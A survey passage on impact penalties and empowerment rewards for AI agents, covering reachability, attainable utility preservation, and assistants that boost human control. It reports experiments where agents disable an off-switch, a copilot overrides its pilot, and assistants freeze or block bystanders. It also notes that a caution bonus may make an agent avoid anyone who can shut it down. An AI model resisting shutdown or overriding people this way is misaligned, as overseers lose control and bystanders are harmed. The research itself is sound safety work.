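R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a world without randomness, it is γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps needed, or 0 if the agent can't get there. Suppose γ is 1 and only two vases matter, each either whole or broken, which makes four possible states. With both vases whole, the agent can still reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two states within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. Each further broken vase would add less, so the penalty for breaking fifty would be almost the same as for breaking a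 hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states deserve more weight.

In one test of the penalty, a box blocked an agent's way to a goal in a grid. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushed it to the right, where the agent could still move it. The agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. Agents with no penalty took the short route. Agents penalised for the difficulty of returning to the baseline also took it, since neither push could be fully undone. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

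Penalising a loss of empowerment would be less reliable, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not on which ones. A robot could destroy a dish of sushi, put a vase in its place and still have the same empowerment.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn other rewards. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the one they really want. Q_i(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent receives

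r = task reward − λ·Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 6 and 4 if a robot waits, but 3 and 5 if it pushes a crate. The values change by 3 and 1, a total of 4, which is 0.4 of the waiting total of 10. Multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.27 for pushing the crate.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain this choice with a grid where an off-switch ended the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. An agent that has been switched off can't earn any reward, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. An agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch and went on to its goal, while one penalised for changes in either direction left the switch alone and missed the reward for reaching the goal. The second agent did this without being told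 that the switch mattered, since its 30 auxiliary rewards were random.

This result required planning. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of 249. Comparing only these two values gives a difference of 1, although being switched off would reduce the value by far more. The successful agent avoided this mistake by simulating what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps. A version without this simulation disabled the switch.

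A strong penalty can also stop an agent from doing its job. In these grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so it incurred a penalty of exactly λ. Finishing the task therefore gave a net reward of 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the usual setting. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ automatically while the agent operates, and replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but people still have to define which outcomes are undesirable.

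### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. The table shows three options.

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Saves a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignores damage that would also follow from doing nothing |

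Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to preserve the starting state has a reason to prevent it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an agent compared with a world where it never acted is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward for rescuing the vase, the agent can end this penalty by letting the vase break.

In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents avoided both mistakes when they were penalised by comparison with a world where they had skipped only their latest action. To catch delayed damage, such as placing a vase on a moving belt, the method again has to simulate what happens next. It also needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

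An agent that always does nothing receives no penalty under this baseline, even if someone nearby needs help. Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own abilities, not those of the people around it.

### Rewarding a person's control

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot should act to increase a person's empowerment:

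E_human(s) = max over p(a_h) of I(A_h; S_h | s)

A_h stands for the person's possible actions and S_h for what the person later observes. The robot chooses its actions to raise this value. Salge and Polani add two other kinds of control to approximate the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and protect itself. They want to avoid rules written in words because robots would have to interpret terms such as "harm".

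| Asimov's law | Control the robot should increase |
|---|---|
| Protect people | The person's control over what the person observes |
| Obey people | The person's control over what the robot observes |
| Protect itself | The robot's control over what the robot observes |

In one simulation, a laser blocked a person's path but could not harm the robot. The person had the most empowerment when the robot stood in the beam so they could pass. The robot had a reason to do this only when the person was close enough to get past the laser within the simulation's short planning horizon. The robot lowered the person's empowerment when it stood right beside them, because it got in their way.

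The second kind of control keeps the robot responsive. It increases if the robot reacts consistently to a person's gestures, even if it always goes left when the person points right. The person can then learn to steer the robot, although this is weaker than obedience.

The three kinds of control can conflict. In another simulation, a safety system switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person, so the robot had more empowerment if it kept its distance. Salge and Polani also note that control over a shared variable is limited, so when the person gained control over the robot's position, the robot lost it. They do not claim that the three measures give a complete account of ethical behaviour.

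### Help without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested whether increasing the person's empowerment could avoid this step. Their assistant receives

r = r_original + c·E_human

where r_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

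Du and colleagues simulated a person who wanted to reach a goal in a grid but was trapped by heavy blocks. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
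|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% | 50% |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% | 55% |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. But when there were only two candidate goals and one was right, goal inference was faster than the empowerment method. From the centre, the person needed an average of 2.6 steps with goal inference and 4.8 with empowerment.

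Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live use, so they simulated 10 random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Participants landed successfully in 33% of attempts with a copilot rewarded for this variation and in 17% with one that was not. The first copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft. Participants also rated their control higher on average with it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

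When c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering kept many landing places within reach, but the pilot could not land at any of them.

Later methods make the reward easier to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards the assistant when the person's latest action helps to predict what happens later:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g)

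Here a_R and a_H are the actions of the assistant and the person, and g is a later state. Neural networks learn φ, φ′ and ψ from experience, so that the products of φ and φ′ with ψ(g) are each high when g is likely to follow. The difference between the two products shows how much the person's action adds to the prediction. This estimates the person's effective empowerment, not their potential empowerment.

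### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Coding assistants often suggest long passages that start well and then make a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues trained assistants to complete only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer. Their training data came from finished programs. At a random point in each one, they selected the longest continuation for which

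−log₂ π(continuation | program so far) < η

where π is the probability that a language model assigns to the continuation. With η = 0.32, this probability has to be above about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.84. Adding the fourth would lower it to 0.42.

The researchers first tested the method on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with a Llama-3.1-8B assistant using the method, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative tested with that model.

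In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9.

The connection with empowerment is loose because the entropy of the programmer's next token is only an upper limit on how much control that token gives them. Predictable text therefore offers little control, but so may unpredictable text. The study also compared a trained assistant with an untrained one, so part of the preference may come from the extra training on code. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent, but say their method avoids this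 risk because it concerns the user's control.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person may still harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three agents in 5 × 5 grids: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes.

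One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps. Another learned to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither reward included the bystander. For each trained assistant, the researchers calculated

loss = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

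| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant had to work on neighbouring boxes, but not when it could move any box. The results differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

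Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the greatest losses. One assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged the boxes to form a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it would not help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as damage because a random assistant sometimes moves the box, but an impact penalty that compares the assistant's actions with doing nothing would not.

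They also prove a general condition for harm. Suppose that, compared with the random assistant, the assistant makes 10 more choices that help the user but each reduce the bystander's control by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then ends up with less control overall unless the assistant's other effects give back at least 2 bits.

These rates do not predict how often real assistants would harm bystanders. Boxes were deliberately placed around the user, which gave the assistant something to do. The estimate of empowerment also assumed that everyone else moved at random for the next three steps, so it reflects the options in the positions the assistant created more than how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

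Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward reduced the harm. In a further test, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of 110 layouts. An assistant that maximised the sum of both raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

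The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose the weights. Musk's proposal to maximise humanity's freedom of action has the same problem on a much larger scale, and total freedom could rise while some people lost most of theirs.

### When more options do not help

Suppose a person at a junction with three rooms, each with a single door, wants to enter one and stay there. They have 2 bits of one-step empowerment at the junction, where they can wait or enter any room, but only 1 bit inside a room, where they can stay or leave. An assistant that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to block the door of the room they want, because the junction would still offer about 1.58 bits. The hovering copilot failed in much the same way. Giving the original task more weight can prevent this, but only if the designers know what the task is.

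Measuring control over a longer period does not always solve the problem. Salge and Polani note that laws often restrict people's freedom in the short term to prevent lasting damage, for example to the environment. A robot that looked only a few steps ahead would oppose such restrictions. One that looked far enough ahead might support them, but the calculation would be much harder and the robot could justify more interference.

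An assistant could inflate a person's empowerment with some of the same tricks that inflate a robot's. For example, it could give the person a dial that controls nothing, which would raise their empowerment as long as they could see the settings.

The assistant also has to know what the person can do and perceive. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot operates four doors. The person cannot fit through one of them, and another leads somewhere the person can already reach. A robot with the wrong model of the person's body might open the door they cannot fit through. If it assumed a wheelchair user could climb stairs, it might clear the staircase and leave boxes on the ramp. Including bystanders makes this harder because the assistant needs such a model for each of them.

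### An agent's own control as a caution bonus

Designers can also use the agent's own empowerment to make it more careful. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, added it to an ordinary task reward:

r = (1 at the goal, otherwise 0) + β·empowerment

The agent was a ball in a square arena with a wall across the middle. Two tunnels led through the wall, a narrow one close to the goal and a wider one further away. The agent had less empowerment in the narrow tunnel, because it often hit the sides and could reach fewer places within five steps. As β increased, the trained agent came to prefer the longer route through the wider tunnel.

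Zhao and colleagues call the open areas safer because an agent with many options can avoid more dangers. But hitting a wall did no damage in this experiment, and they show only the routes the agent took. The result is evidence that the bonus changes where an agent goes, but not that it prevents accidents. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot that followed a person while acting to preserve its own empowerment. The robot kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage between them, but avoiding the passage could also make it lose the person.

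The bonus has to stay small because, with the discount factor of 0.95 used in the tunnel experiment, a steady bonus above about 0.05 per step would make it better to remain in the open than to collect the single point at the goal. Potential-based shaping would remove this danger, but it would also leave the best route unchanged, and the bonus is meant to change that route. A caution bonus may also discourage an agent from approaching anyone who can switch it off, because being switched off ends its control.

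### Limits on variables and energy

Designers can limit which kinds of control an agent is rewarded for. Ji and colleagues did this by measuring empowerment only over a robot's ball or a game character's inventory. A robot rewarded for control over a ball gets no reward for controlling an unrelated dial, but it may still knock people over on its way to the ball, because the restriction doesn't limit the damage it can do while pursuing that control.

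Belikov's energy limit would change the environment instead, forcing an agent to leave a favourite switch to recharge. This would interrupt the behaviour without making the switch less attractive. Suppose a robot earns 6.64 bits per step at a dial with 100 settings, has enough energy for 100 steps there, and needs 20 steps to recharge and return, earning 2 bits per step during that time. It would still average about 5.9 bits per step, so its best plan may be to alternate between the dial and the charger. It would also have a new reason to keep others away from the charger. Belikov proposes the limit as an experiment and has not yet reported results.
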